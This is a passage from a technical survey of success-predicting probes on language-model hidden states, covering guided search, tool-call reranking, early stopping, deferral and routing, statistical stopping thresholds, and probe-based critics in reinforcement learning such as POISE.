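Xu and colleagues tested this by setting the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer to zero while a 7-billion-parameter model solved MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Its accuracy fell from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Zeroing the same number of random neurons left accuracy at 74.6% on average, and zeroing neurons selected by Wanda, a method for finding important weights, lowered it to an average of 65.8%.

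They then compared reasoning with factual recall, zeroing the value neurons in the second layer only:

| Benchmark | Task | Original accuracy | After zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Competition mathematics | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | Science questions | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | Factual recall | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions | Factual recall | 27.2% | 24.2% |

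The model clearly depends on these numbers when it reasons, but it is less clear that this is because they encode expected reward. A mathematical solution takes many more tokens than a recalled fact, so damage that makes each token slightly less reliable could produce the same pattern. Xu and colleagues call their causal evidence preliminary and note that the selected neurons may vary between sets of rollouts and may overlap with neurons that simply have very large activations. Four further controls, including one that zeroes unusually large activations, caused much smaller losses in the layer tested.

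Reinforcement learning does not seem to create the value neurons. Xu and colleagues compared the top 1% of neurons in a base model with the top 1% in a version trained by reinforcement learning. Of the distinct neurons across the two sets, 28% appeared in both, compared with 0.5% expected by chance.

### Search with the dopamine probe

In the search experiment, the policy writes four candidates at each paragraph boundary and continues from the one with the highest predicted δ. All four share the same earlier text and therefore the same V(s), so ranking them by δ gives the same order as ranking them by the value of the new state, and the difficulty of the question doesn't affect the comparison. Ranking by δ would not work for comparing different paths in a beam search, where a paragraph that raises the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.5 has a larger δ than one that raises it from 0.7 to 0.8,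 even though it leaves a lower chance of success.

Averaged over three policies, the guided search solved 72.3% of the MATH500 problems tested, compared with 61.3% for always taking the most likely token. Picking one of the four candidates at random solved 66.1%, so almost half of the 11-point gain requires no probe. The guided search's gain over random choice ranged from 2.3 to 8.3 points. Asking the policy itself whether each candidate was right gave 67.3%.

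Xu and colleagues averaged these results over three random seeds but give no error ranges. One baseline also looks odd, because majority voting usually beats a single random sample but scored 12.5 points lower for one policy. A test on a different dataset gives better evidence for the probe. After training on MATH500, it reached 94.4% on GSM8K with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 90.7% for random choice. None of the baselines was a separate process reward model that reads the text.

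### Costs compared with text-based models

Unlike a text-based process reward model, a probe doesn't have to read every candidate step. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a policy with 1.7 billion parameters writes up to 48 candidates per round, and reward models with 1.7 or 4 billion parameters rank them. By the usual estimate of two operations per parameter per token, the larger reward model needs about 1.6 trillion operations to read a 200-token step. A probe the size of Xu and colleagues' dopamine probe needs about 260,000 operations for a hidden state of 4,096 numbers.

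Replacing a reward model with a probe saves a much smaller share of the compute for the whole search than for scoring alone, because the policy still has to write all the candidates. A reward model as large as the policy needs roughly as many operations to read a step as the policy needs to write it, so using a probe instead cuts the total by about half. It probably cuts the time by less, since a reward model can process all the tokens of a step at once, while the policy writes them one at a time.

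*ReProbe* (2025) reports that a small scorer that uses hidden states to rate each step matches or beats far larger process reward models on mathematics, planning and question answering. Combining the two scores worked better than using either alone, which suggests their errors partly differ. Unlike a text-based model, the small scorer needs retraining for each new policy.

### Tool calls

AI agents act by writing tool calls, which are structured requests to other software. A call to a monitoring service, for example, has parameters for the server's identifier and the time window. *Getting the Parameters Right* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined failed calls by seven leading models and found that only 2.1% broke the required format. The rest were correctly formatted but had wrong values, which a format check can't catch.

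Yu and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the hidden state just before the model writes each parameter value. On ParamBench, their collection of cloud-networking tasks, the regression predicted whether the value would be correct with an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.914 for the model's token probabilities. These figures pool different parameters and tasks, so they include credit for recognizing which parameters are hard.

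As with readings at the last prompt token, the probe can't distinguish two calls that are identical up to a parameter, even if they then fill in different values. It can distinguish them only at later parameters.

Although the probe reads the call partway through, Yu and colleagues use it to rerank complete calls. The policy generates one call by always choosing the most likely token, then samples 8 or 12 more. Each call's score is the average over its parameters, and scoring takes one extra pass through the model. Yu and colleagues can then return the top-scoring call, combine values from several calls, or remove doubtful parameters. They use training data to choose among these strategies for each domain.

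On two benchmarks, reranking raised the share of perfectly correct calls by 4.2 points on average for models without task-specific training and by 4.6 points for models with it. One model's gain on ParamBench ranged from 3.4 to 10.2 points across training runs, while its gains on six other benchmarks were between 0.4 and 1.0 points.

The same probe can select training data. Yu and colleagues start with a small set of tasks with known answers and a larger or similar number without them, then proceed as follows:

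1. Fine-tune the base model on the tasks with answers.
2. Train the probe on calls that this model samples for the same tasks.
3. Have the model write seven calls for each task without an answer.
4. Keep the highest-scoring call if its average score passes a threshold, usually 0.9.
5. Fine-tune the base model again on the original answers and the calls that passed.

The results are averages over five models and seven benchmarks. Prompting alone gave 19.7% perfectly correct calls, and fine-tuning on the known answers gave 51.6%. Adding all of the model's own calls raised this to 53.9%, and adding only those selected by the probe raised it to 59.6%. Adding the same number of calls selected by token probability lowered it to 44.2%. Adding the probe-selected calls improved on the known answers alone in all 35 combinations of model and benchmark, though nearly all the results come from single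 training runs.

A probe still worked well on the next training checkpoint, with an AUROC of 0.982, but on a different benchmark of nested calls the AUROC was only 0.770 for one model and 0.711 for another. Yu and colleagues therefore train a separate probe for each domain. A threshold of 0.9 on an unsuitable probe would let many wrong calls into the training data.

### Asking a question when the score is low

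A low score can also prompt the model to reconsider a step. In *What Am I Missing?* (Luo, Dahan and Zhu, 2026), a "student" model pauses during a mathematics problem and writes several possible questions about its latest step. A small probe reads the student's hidden states before and after each question and predicts how often the student will reach the correct answer. If the lowest prediction is 0.6 or less, the question with the highest prediction goes to a "teacher", which is usually the same model. The student then rewrites the step with the teacher's reply in its context.

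Luo and colleagues evaluate the predictions with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome. A score of 0 is perfect, and always predicting 0.5 gives 0.25. In the main text, they report scores from 0.157 for a 1.7-billion-parameter model to 0.121 for a 14-billion-parameter one, and say that calibration improves with size. But their appendix lists 0.197 and 0.195 for these two models and 0.209 for one with 4 billion parameters, so the improvement is doubtful. Even the better scores are hard to judge without the success rate, because if 80% of the answers are correct, predicting 0.8 every time gives 0.16.

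The questions did little for accuracy. In the version that pauses only where a text-based process reward model gives a low score, the system intervened in 14% of cases. The answer before the intervention was wrong in 51.4% of those cases, so the combined filter was fairly good at finding wrong answers. Yet accuracy rose by only 0.22 percentage points across all cases with an intervention, and by 0.031 points overall. When the system instead checked the probe at regular intervals, without the reward model, accuracy fell by 1.31 points in the cases where it intervened.

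The small average effect combines large gains and large losses. The intervention raised accuracy by 19.3 points in the 28 cases where all five of the student's original answers were wrong, but lowered it by 13.8 points in the 135 cases where all five were correct. Asking the student about a step seems to make it revise that step whether or not it was wrong. The 4-billion-parameter model improved from 90.6% to 93.1% on GSM8K but fell from 86.6% to 85.6% on MATH500.

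### Selecting text and changing hidden states

All of these methods use the probe to decide which text to keep or when to ask for a revision, and the policy computes its hidden states in the normal way. *Steering* changes the hidden states themselves, for instance by adding a multiple of the probe's weights:

h′ = h + αw,

where α sets the strength of the push. This raises the probe's score on the changed state automatically. With the toy weights w = (0.8, 0.5) and α = 1, the weighted sum increases by 0.89, so a rollout that had a predicted success of 0.29 now gets 0.50. Not a word of its text has changed. The later text need not improve either, as Nwadike and colleagues' number-puzzle experiment showed.

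Steering along other directions can be useful. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) steers language models that check solutions step by step, to counter their tendency to approve wrong steps. On one benchmark, steering a 1.7-billion-parameter checker raised its F1 score, which combines missed errors and false alarms, 3.7 points above that of a majority vote over four checks, with about a quarter of the computation. This gain was measured against known labels. The probe's own score can't show whether steering helped, because steering along the probe's weights raises that score even when the answers get worse.

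## Stopping early, abstaining and passing a question on

A success probe can also be used to decide whether the policy should keep writing. Reasoning models often continue checking an answer long after finding it, which takes extra time and computation. The simplest remedy is to split the reasoning at each intermediate answer, use the probe to estimate from the hidden state the chance that the answer is correct, and stop at the first answer whose estimate exceeds a threshold.

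Suppose a model writes 2,600 tokens of reasoning about a problem whose correct answer is 48.

| Tokens so far | Intermediate answer | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 36 | 0.31 |
| 900 | 42 | 0.58 |
| 1,300 | 48 | 0.93 |
| 1,900 | 48 | 0.95 |
| 2,600 | 48 | 0.97 |

With a threshold of 0.9, the program stops after 1,300 tokens, returns 48 and saves half the reasoning. With a threshold of 0.5, it stops after 900 tokens and returns 42, which is wrong. With a threshold of 0.96, it runs to the end and saves nothing. Over many questions, lowering the threshold saves more tokens but produces more wrong answers.

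A threshold of 0.9 doesn't guarantee that 90% of returned answers are correct, even if the probe is well calibrated, because the program checks the score repeatedly. If each wrong answer has an independent 3% chance of scoring above 0.9, and the model would produce ten wrong answers before the right one, the program has a 26% chance of stopping too soon.

A probe that only detects whether a question is easy would give the same score throughout a trace. The program would then stop at the first answer on easy questions and never stop early on hard ones. That can save tokens, but the probe's score wouldn't distinguish 42 from 48 in the example.

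### Savings at intermediate answers

Zhang and colleagues tested this rule with the probes described earlier. They trained probes for six open reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters: QwQ-32B and five Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the reasoning of its larger R1 model. They used at most 1,000 training questions from each of GSM8K, MATH, the AIME and KnowLogic, a set of multiple-choice logic puzzles. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash graded the intermediate answer in each chunk of reasoning, and the researchers merged any chunk without an answer into the nearest chunk that had one.

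Most probes had an AUROC above 0.7 on the kind of question they were trained on. The probe for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model exceeded 0.9 on the AIME, although that test set has only 30 problems. Expected calibration error ranged from 0.01 to 0.14. The AUROCs pool chunks from different questions, so a probe can raise its score partly by recognizing easy questions. A probe on a Llama model without long reasoning did much worse on MATH than one on the reasoning model built from the same base, even when both predicted only whether the final answer was correct.

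Zhang and colleagues tested early stopping on MATH with one of the six models, the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Without early stopping, it solved 88.6% of the problems. A probe threshold of 0.9 gave the same accuracy with 19% fewer tokens. A threshold of 0.85 used 24% fewer tokens and gave 88.2%, a loss of about two problems out of 500. They also compared the probe with a fixed rule that stops every question after the same number of intermediate answers. At a similar token count, the probe reached 87.4% with a threshold of 0.8, and the fixed rule reached about 82.5%.

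Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model overthinks because it encodes whether its answer is correct but doesn't use this information efficiently. The savings show that much of the reasoning was unnecessary for the final answer, but not why the model continued. The probe learned from an answer key, and nobody changed the hidden states to see whether this affected when the model stopped. The five DeepSeek models learned by imitating R1's traces, so they may keep checking simply because R1 did. The test also cut complete traces at the chosen chunk and measured the savings in tokens. A live system has to detect when an intermediate answer has appeared, and fewer tokens don't always mean a shorter wait.

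A later comparison is less favorable to hidden states. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, used a fixed token budget as the baseline, stopping the model after the same number of tokens on every question and asking for an answer. They set each method's threshold or budget so that stopping early would spoil the answers to at most 5% of all questions. With Qwen3-8B, a linear probe on hidden states saved 14.1% of the tokens on MATH500, and the budget saved 13.7%. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions across academic subjects, the probe saved 18.9% and the budget 31.1%.

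The probe was fairly weak, with an AUROC of 0.69 on the mathematics and 0.73 on MMLU-Pro. This may be because it read the hidden state at fixed token counts rather than when the model had just reached an answer, which is where Zhang and colleagues found the signal strongest.

Dong and colleagues also tested a classifier based on trial answers, which the model is prompted to give at up to 14 points. The classifier uses each answer's token probabilities and whether the answer has changed. It saved 25.2% on MATH-500 and 26.0% on MMLU-Pro, so the trial answers were much more informative than the hidden states on the mathematics problems.

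### Trial answers and measured time

Asking for trial answers takes extra computation. *SpecExit* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by adding the stopping signal to speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them all at once. The draft model already uses the main model's hidden states, and SpecExit gives it three more outputs: confidence, progress through the reasoning, and the number of tokens still needed.

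To make the training labels, Yang and colleagues cut off complete reasoning traces after each paragraph and found the earliest paragraph after which the model gave its original answer. The target is therefore whether more reasoning would change the answer, not whether the answer is correct. During generation, the program smooths the three signals over recent steps and ends the reasoning at a paragraph break once all three pass their thresholds.

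The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Thinking as percentages of the tokens and time that ordinary full reasoning takes. DEER is an earlier method that prompts the model for trial answers. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Benchmark | DEER tokens | DEER time | Speculative decoding alone, time | SpecExit tokens | SpecExit time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68% | 148% | 90% | 46% | 49% |
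| MATH500 | 73% | 98% | 75% | 71% | 69% |
| AIME | 91% | 90% | 77% | 91% | 85% |
| GPQA Diamond | 100% | 155% | 65% | 78% | 42% |

On GSM8K, DEER reduced the number of tokens generated by a third but increased the running time by almost half. SpecExit roughly halved both tokens and time. On MATH500, most of SpecExit's time saving came from speculative decoding. On the AIME, SpecExit generated fewer tokens than speculative decoding alone but took longer.

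With the 8-billion-parameter Llama that Zhang and colleagues also used, SpecExit was 2.5 times as fast on GSM8K as speculative decoding alone. The number of tokens fell by 66%. Accuracy was 75.3%, compared with 79.3% for speculative decoding and 76.4% for ordinary generation. Speculative decoding shouldn't change a model's accuracy, so the gap between the last two figures suggests that differences of a few points may be noise.

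Generating trial answers need not be slow. Dong and colleagues ran their classifier on software that reuses the computation already done for the earlier reasoning. The classifier used 9.6 trial answers per question on MATH-500, and its time per generated token stayed within 2% of the time for full reasoning. Without this reuse, the time per token was at most 4% higher. DEER's long running times may therefore be due as much to the particular setup as to the method.

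### Deciding before any reasoning

Stopping before the reasoning starts would save the most computation. Many reasoning models can skip the reasoning if the prompt contains a short canned thought, such as a statement that the thinking is finished, followed by the end-of-reasoning marker. In *The Zero-Step Thinking*, Tan, He and colleagues (2025) studied whether early-stopping methods can decide when to skip the reasoning. One method was a probe like Zhang and colleagues', which reads the hidden state after the canned thought. Because that thought is the same for every question and contains no attempt at the problem, the probe has only the model's processing of the question to predict whether a direct answer would be correct.

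On MATH-500, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 93.0% of the problems with full reasoning, using 4,100 tokens on average, and 78.0% with direct answers, using 781. Using the probe to choose between the two gave 92.2% with 3,950 tokens, a saving of about 4%. On GSM8K, the probe saved 17% of the tokens and lost 0.7 points of accuracy. Tan and colleagues picked the best thresholds by hand after seeing the results, so these savings are optimistic. At some other thresholds, the probe did worse than choosing at random. The probe's calibration error was 0.13 on MATH-500, 0.40 on the AIME and 0.53 on GPQA Diamond.

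The choice of whether to reason also matters less for larger models. The 32-billion-parameter model wrote more tokens on the AIME when told to skip its reasoning (13,933) than when allowed to reason (11,155). Tan and colleagues suggest that the model restarts its reasoning inside the answer.

### Deferring and routing

A low score can trigger other actions, such as withholding the answer, reasoning for longer or passing the question to a larger model. Alkiek and colleagues combine these in HARISSA, a system for organizations that can't send their data to an outside service. They evaluate it by the cost

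P(wrong answer delivered) + λ × seconds + μ × P(question deferred to a person),

where λ is the cost of a second's wait and μ the cost of a deferral, both measured in wrong answers. If a deferral is 0.3 times as bad as a wrong answer, it pays to defer whenever a calibrated probe puts the chance of success below 0.7. The cost of waiting works the same way. In one experiment Alkiek and colleagues treat 10 seconds as equal to one percentage point of accuracy. Reasoning about a question from MedQA, a set of clinical exam questions, takes 81 seconds on average, so once the model has answered directly, reasoning is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than 8.1 points. On average it raises accuracy by 7.4 points, so the system needs to pick out the questions where it helps more.

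HARISSA tries its options from cheapest to most expensive. A probe on the prefill state can skip any option except the last. After each answer, a probe on the answer state either accepts it or moves on to the next option. If the final answer scores too low, the system can defer the question to a person.

A probe applied after the model answers is considerably better than one applied at prefill, before it answers. For a model with 4 billion parameters on MedQA, the answer probe reaches an AUROC of 0.83 and the prefill probe 0.63. A classifier that reads only the question text reaches 0.53, close to chance, so the prefill state adds some information about what this model can answer. On BBH, a set of general reasoning tasks, the question text is more predictive. The text classifier reaches 0.74, the prefill probe 0.81 and the answer probe 0.92.

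Alkiek and colleagues obtained these figures after fine-tuning the language model so that its hidden states predict success better, then fitting new linear probes to it. Fine-tuning raised the answer probe's AUROC by 0.12 on MedQA. Across the three tasks tested, it raised the prefill probe's AUROC by at most 0.04 and changed answer accuracy by at most 1.7 points. Without fine-tuning, the whole system was 2.5 points less accurate on MedQA and slightly slower.

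Used alone, the 4-billion-parameter model can answer directly or reason first. On MedQA, direct answers are 78.8% correct and take 9.8 seconds, while reasoning first gives 86.2% in 81.0 seconds. HARISSA reaches 85.7% in 33.0 seconds by answering every question directly, then reasoning about the 29% whose direct answers score low. Reasoning about a random 29% would give about 81%. The prefill probe plays no part in this result because its skip threshold, tuned on separate data, was zero. Relying on the prefill probe alone gave 85.2% in 55.1 seconds.

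*Routing* sends each question to one of several models. Deciding from the prefill state to skip a model is very fast, since processing the prompt with the three smallest of four models takes 0.23 seconds in total. With models of 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, HARISSA answered 81.8% of MedQA questions correctly in 11.6 seconds. FrugalGPT and Self-REF, two earlier systems that pass questions to larger models, reached 69.4% and 69.7% in 11.4 seconds.

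Those are weak baselines, because always using the 4-billion-parameter model gives 78.8% in 9.8 seconds. In this experiment, Alkiek and colleagues treat half a second as equal to one point of accuracy. At that rate, HARISSA does slightly worse than the 4-billion-parameter model alone on MedQA and on a second medical benchmark, MedMCQA. It does clearly better on BBH, where it reaches 91.3% in 8.1 seconds and even the slower 9-billion-parameter model reaches 87.3%.

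Running all four models before choosing the answer with the highest probe score gave 89.7% accuracy on MedQA in 66.0 seconds, while the largest model alone gave 88.4% in 29.9 seconds. Picking a correct answer whenever any of the four models had one would give 95.3%, so the scores, which come from a separate probe for each model, are a poor guide to which model is right. Alkiek and colleagues calculated all these times from token counts and speeds measured on one data-center GPU, so they don't directly describe a laptop or phone.

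Deferral worked well with a single model. On MedQA, deferring 8.7% of the questions reduced the share of all questions answered wrongly from 14.3% to 9.7%, so about half of the withheld answers were wrong. Like the looped-model abstention test, this compares answers to different questions, so recognizing hard questions helps. With four models, HARISSA deferred no questions on MedMCQA, even though 39.8% of its answers were wrong. It used the same threshold for deferring as for moving to a larger model, and that threshold had been chosen with deferral switched off. A user who cares mainly about avoiding wrong answers would have to set the deferral threshold separately.

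### Wrong exits on a new domain

All these decisions depend on how often the model is right at a given score, which can change with the questions. The table gives the AUROC of Zhang and colleagues' probes for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, with calibration error in parentheses.

| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 (0.05) | 0.80 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.25) | 0.56 (0.10) |
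| MATH | 0.83 (0.04) | 0.84 (0.03) | 0.76 (0.28) | 0.63 (0.08) |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 (0.17) | 0.74 (0.19) | 0.81 (0.31) | 0.67 (0.07) |

Probes transfer well between GSM8K and MATH. On the AIME, the MATH probe still ranks answers fairly well, but its probabilities are far off. The model's lower accuracy on the AIME could explain much of this error. About 77% of its intermediate answers are correct on MATH and 35% on the AIME, so the odds of a correct answer are roughly six times lower on the AIME. If the scores of correct answers, and those of wrong answers, are distributed the same way on both benchmarks, a score that means odds of 9 to 1 on MATH (0.9) means odds of about 1.5 to 1 on the AIME, or a 60% chance of being correct. A program that stops at 0.9 would then return many wrong answers that the model might have corrected.

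Adjusting for the success rate can't fix other changes. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) tests a probe that stops the model when a question seems to lack necessary information. The probe works on questions similar to those used to set its threshold, but on less similar ones it stops the model on many answerable questions. The paper suggests that the probe had learned spurious correlations.

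### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

Several methods from 2026 set the threshold from an acceptable rate of errors. Dong and colleagues count a question as lost if full reasoning would answer it correctly but the early answer is wrong. They then apply Learn-then-Test, an existing statistical procedure, as follows:

1. Record complete reasoning and early answers on a calibration set of n questions with known answers.
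2. Starting with the strictest threshold, count the questions it loses, k.
3. Compute the probability of losing k or fewer of n questions if the true loss rate were 5%.
4. If this probability is at most 5%, certify the threshold and test the next looser one. Otherwise stop.
5. Use whichever certified threshold requires the least computation.

With 95% confidence, the chosen threshold loses at most 5% of future questions, provided that they come from the same distribution as the calibration set. With 200 calibration questions, a threshold passes the test only if it loses at most four. The limit is well below 5% of 200, which is ten, to allow for chance in the sample. With fewer than 59 questions, no threshold can pass, even one that loses none. The procedure evaluates the outcome of the whole stopping rule on each question, so it accounts for the repeated checks.

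This definition of a loss also changes what the classifier should predict. If full reasoning would fail anyway, stopping early loses nothing, but a correctness probe gives a low score, so the model continues. Dong and colleagues therefore trained their trial-answer classifier to predict whether stopping is safe. Training it to predict correctness instead reduced the token savings by 3.6 to 9.7 points on mathematics with two Qwen3 models, though it did better in three of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark.

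Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Thinking*, add a second threshold for giving up on hopeless questions. The program stops with an answer when confidence passes the upper threshold and gives up when it falls below the lower one, which rises as the model uses more tokens. They set both thresholds from calibration data, with a margin for small samples. The lower threshold saved little when three-quarters of the questions were solvable but a lot when half or more were not. For Qwen3-8B, the procedure could also choose among several signals, and it consistently selected a hidden-state probe trained on AIME problems. Hidden states can thus be the best available signal when the probe's training matches its use, unlike in Dong and colleagues' test.

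A guarantee can also be too strict to save any computation. *TERMINATOR* (2026) reports that Thought Calibration, a 2025 method that applies Learn-then-Test to hidden-state probes, produced a threshold of 1.0 at a tolerance of 1% and never stopped the model early.

The main weakness is that future questions must resemble the calibration set. Dong and colleagues calibrated on one benchmark and tested on another in 44 combinations. Their trial-answer classifier and the token budget each exceeded the 5% limit in 18 of them. Most of the failures came from moving from short problems to long ones. A classifier calibrated on GSM8K lost 21.6% of the questions on MATH-500. Choosing a new threshold with labeled questions from the new benchmark brought the average loss below 5% in all 44 cases, without retraining the classifier. Wang and colleagues found that their thresholds still worked between AIME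 mathematics and GPQA science questions, but the lower threshold worked less well when the new questions required longer reasoning.

*Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) presents a stopping method that needs no labeled questions. The method accumulates evidence after each chunk of reasoning and stops when the total is high enough. Its guarantee relies on Ville's inequality, by which a nonnegative quantity that starts at 1 and is not expected to grow has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often someone checks it. The paper reports a trade-off between accuracy and tokens that matches or improves on the one in *Conformal Thinking*. But the 5% limit applies to false alarms in the signal, not to wrong answers, so a model that grows more confident in a wrong answer can stop early without violating it.

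## Using the probe as the critic in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can use a probe that only separates easy questions from hard ones, even though such a probe can't choose among answers to the same question. A correct answer to a hard question should change the policy more than a correct answer to an easy one, so the training program needs an estimate of how often the policy succeeds on each question. The *critic* supplies this estimate. It is traditionally a second language model about as large as the policy, but a probe can do part of its job with very little computation.

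### The policy gradient and its baseline

In policy-gradient training, the policy samples a response y to a prompt x with probability π(y|x), and the verifier assigns it a reward R. The program then moves the policy's parameters a small step along

(R − b) ∇ log π(y|x).

The second factor, ∇ log π(y|x), is the direction in which the log-probability of this response rises fastest. The first factor, A = R − b, is the *advantage*, which is the reward minus a prediction of it, the *baseline* b. A positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. If the policy solves a question 90% of the time and b = 0.9, a correct answer has an advantage of 0.1 and a wrong one has −0.9. If it solves a question 10% of the time and b = 0.1, a correct answer has an advantage of 0.9.

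The baseline leaves the expected update unchanged, provided that it doesn't depend on the sampled response. Since ∇ log π = ∇π / π, its average contribution is

E[b ∇ log π(y|x)] = b Σ π(y|x) · ∇π(y|x) / π(y|x) = b ∇ Σ π(y|x)

= b ∇ 1 = 0,

where the sums run over all possible responses, whose probabilities always add up to 1.

The baseline changes how noisy the updates are. Suppose a toy policy has one parameter θ and answers correctly with probability sigmoid(θ), currently 0.5. The gradient of the log-probability is then 0.5 for the correct answer and −0.5 for the wrong one. With rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, the update is 0.5 half the time and 0 the other half, which averages 0.25. With a baseline of b = 0.5, the correct answer gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the wrong one gives (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25, so the average stays the same and the updates no longer vary.

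The prediction doesn't have to be accurate for this to be safe. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) points out that a poorly trained critic used only as a baseline can make the updates noisier, but it doesn't bias them.

### Baselines in PPO and GRPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind most early training on human feedback, learns its baseline with a separate critic network. *What Broke & Why* (2026) estimates that this second model roughly doubles memory use. The critic also needs its own training, which can fail in its own ways. But having a critic means PPO needs only one rollout per prompt, and because the critic makes a prediction at every token, different parts of a response can get different advantages.

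Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no critic. It samples K responses to each prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. If six of eight responses are correct, the baseline is 0.75, so each correct response gets an advantage of 0.25 and each wrong one gets −0.75. The original version also divides these advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The average includes the response's own reward, which breaks the independence condition, but Venkatraman and colleagues show that this only multiplies every advantage by (K − 1)/K.

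GRPO computes its baseline from a group of responses to the same prompt. With a fixed number of rollouts per update, larger groups mean fewer different prompts. The program also has to wait for the slowest response in each group, as Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) note in *S3AC*. If all the responses in a group succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them. Even a group of eight gives only a rough estimate of the baseline. Venkatraman and colleagues calculate that averaging the other seven rewards gives a standard error of 0.19 for a prompt that the policy solves half the time.

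Whether PPO or GRPO is better depends on how many rollouts each update uses. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) compared them in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* across more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally led when updates used few rollouts, and GRPO caught up as the number grew. On tasks in a computer terminal, PPO with 128 rollouts per update matched GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. With 2,048 rollouts the methods tied, and GRPO needed 18% to 29% less compute. These terminal results come from one training run per setting.

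Full-size critics can still help very large models. Shen and colleagues trained a 397-billion-parameter model with one, and it averaged 87.3% on five benchmarks, compared with 85.1% for a modern variant of GRPO. A probe could offer some of the same benefit without a second model to train.

### POISE

Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, built such a method, called POISE (Policy Optimization with Internal State Value Estimation). Each training step proceeds as follows:

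1. The policy samples two independent responses to each prompt, and the verifier grades both.
2. The program collects a list of features from each response.
3. A linear regressor turns each list into a score, which estimates the policy's success rate on the prompt.
4. Each response gets the other response's score as its baseline.
5. The program updates the policy with the resulting advantages.
6. The program updates the regressor with the new rewards.

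The features come from three sources. For Qwen3-4B, the first two are average hidden states from layer 19, one over the last ten prompt tokens and the other over the last ten reasoning tokens, with 2,560 numbers each. The third is the policy's average uncertainty about the next token, measured separately over the whole response, the reasoning and the final answer. These three measurements bring the total to 5,123 numbers. The policy update already computes the hidden states, so collecting them takes no extra pass through the model.

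The regressor is a ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large weights, and POISE clips its output to the range from 0 to 1. Its training target for a response is the average reward of the *other* responses to the same prompt, so it learns to predict how well the policy does on that prompt. In POISE there is only one other response, so the target is 1 or 0. The regressor's inputs include features of the response itself, which can help because high uncertainty in one attempt, for example, can be a sign that the question is hard.

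The table works through one pair in which the first response is correct and the second is wrong.

| Response | Reward | Own score | Baseline (the other's score) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 − 0.7 = −0.7 |

The pair also gives the regressor two new training examples: the features of response 1 with target 0, and the features of response 2 with target 1. A simpler method, RLOO, uses the other response's actual reward as the baseline, which would give advantages of 1 and −1 here. If both responses had been correct, RLOO would give both an advantage of 0, so the policy would learn nothing from them, while POISE would give advantages of 0.5 and 0.3.

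The policy changes at every step, so the regressor must change with it. For the first 16 steps, POISE uses the other response's reward as the baseline and stores examples in a buffer. After that, it refits the regressor at each step on the buffer and the newest examples. POISE computes all the advantages for a batch before the regressor trains on it, because refitting first would leak each reward into its own baseline. The leak would occur because the reward of response 1 is the training target for the features of response 2, and those features determine the baseline of response 1. For training on several domains, POISE keeps one regressor for mathematics, one for code and one for everything else.

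On held-out mathematics prompts, the regressor's predictions correlated at 0.83 with the average reward over eight rollouts, with a mean absolute error of 0.12. Choi and colleagues also compared it with a separately trained critic as large as the policy, on 20 combinations of model and dataset. The regressor had the smaller error in 16 and the higher correlation in 18. It had an advantage in this comparison, because the critic's input was only the prompt, without a response. Both trained on just 4,096 examples, which may be too few for a full-size network. During training with Qwen3-4B, Choi and colleagues checked the regressor against fresh rollouts every 40 steps, and its accuracy didn't decline.

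Other methods also use the policy's own network. *SAPO* (2026) trains a single transformer both to write responses and to predict their value, so the value predictions help shape the policy's weights, whereas the regressor in POISE only reads the hidden states. *Hista and Numca* (2026) describes a method that estimates the value of a state without a trained probe, by averaging the outcomes of rollouts with similar hidden states. Choi and colleagues point out that this method needs many rollouts per prompt to find close matches.

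### Results

Choi and colleagues trained two models on 92,000 questions from six domains, including mathematics, code, science and logic. The table shows the average score over 17 benchmarks. DAPO is a refined version of GRPO that filters out groups in which all responses succeed or all fail. All methods used the same number of rollouts per update.

| Method | Rollouts per prompt | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
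|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 50.16 | 34.79 |
| RLOO | 2 | 56.42 | 48.32 |
| DAPO | 8 | 56.75 | 47.96 |
| PPO | 1 | 57.24 | 49.33 |
| POISE | 2 | 58.10 | 49.92 |

The comparison with RLOO is the cleanest test of the probe, because only the baseline differs. POISE leads by 1.68 points on Qwen3-4B and 1.60 on OLMo-3-7B. RLOO itself roughly matches DAPO despite its much cruder baseline, probably because it covers four times as many prompts per update. Choi and colleagues show why this helps. With B rollouts in total and m per prompt, the covariance of the update is

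Σ_w / B + m Σ_b / B,

where Σ_w measures how much the updates vary between responses to the same prompt, and Σ_b how much they vary between prompts. For a given baseline, only the second term depends on m, and it grows eightfold when m goes from 1 to 8. Choi and colleagues confirmed the effect by giving both allocations the same precomputed baselines. Using eight rollouts per prompt gave noisier updates, especially when the prompts came from many domains.

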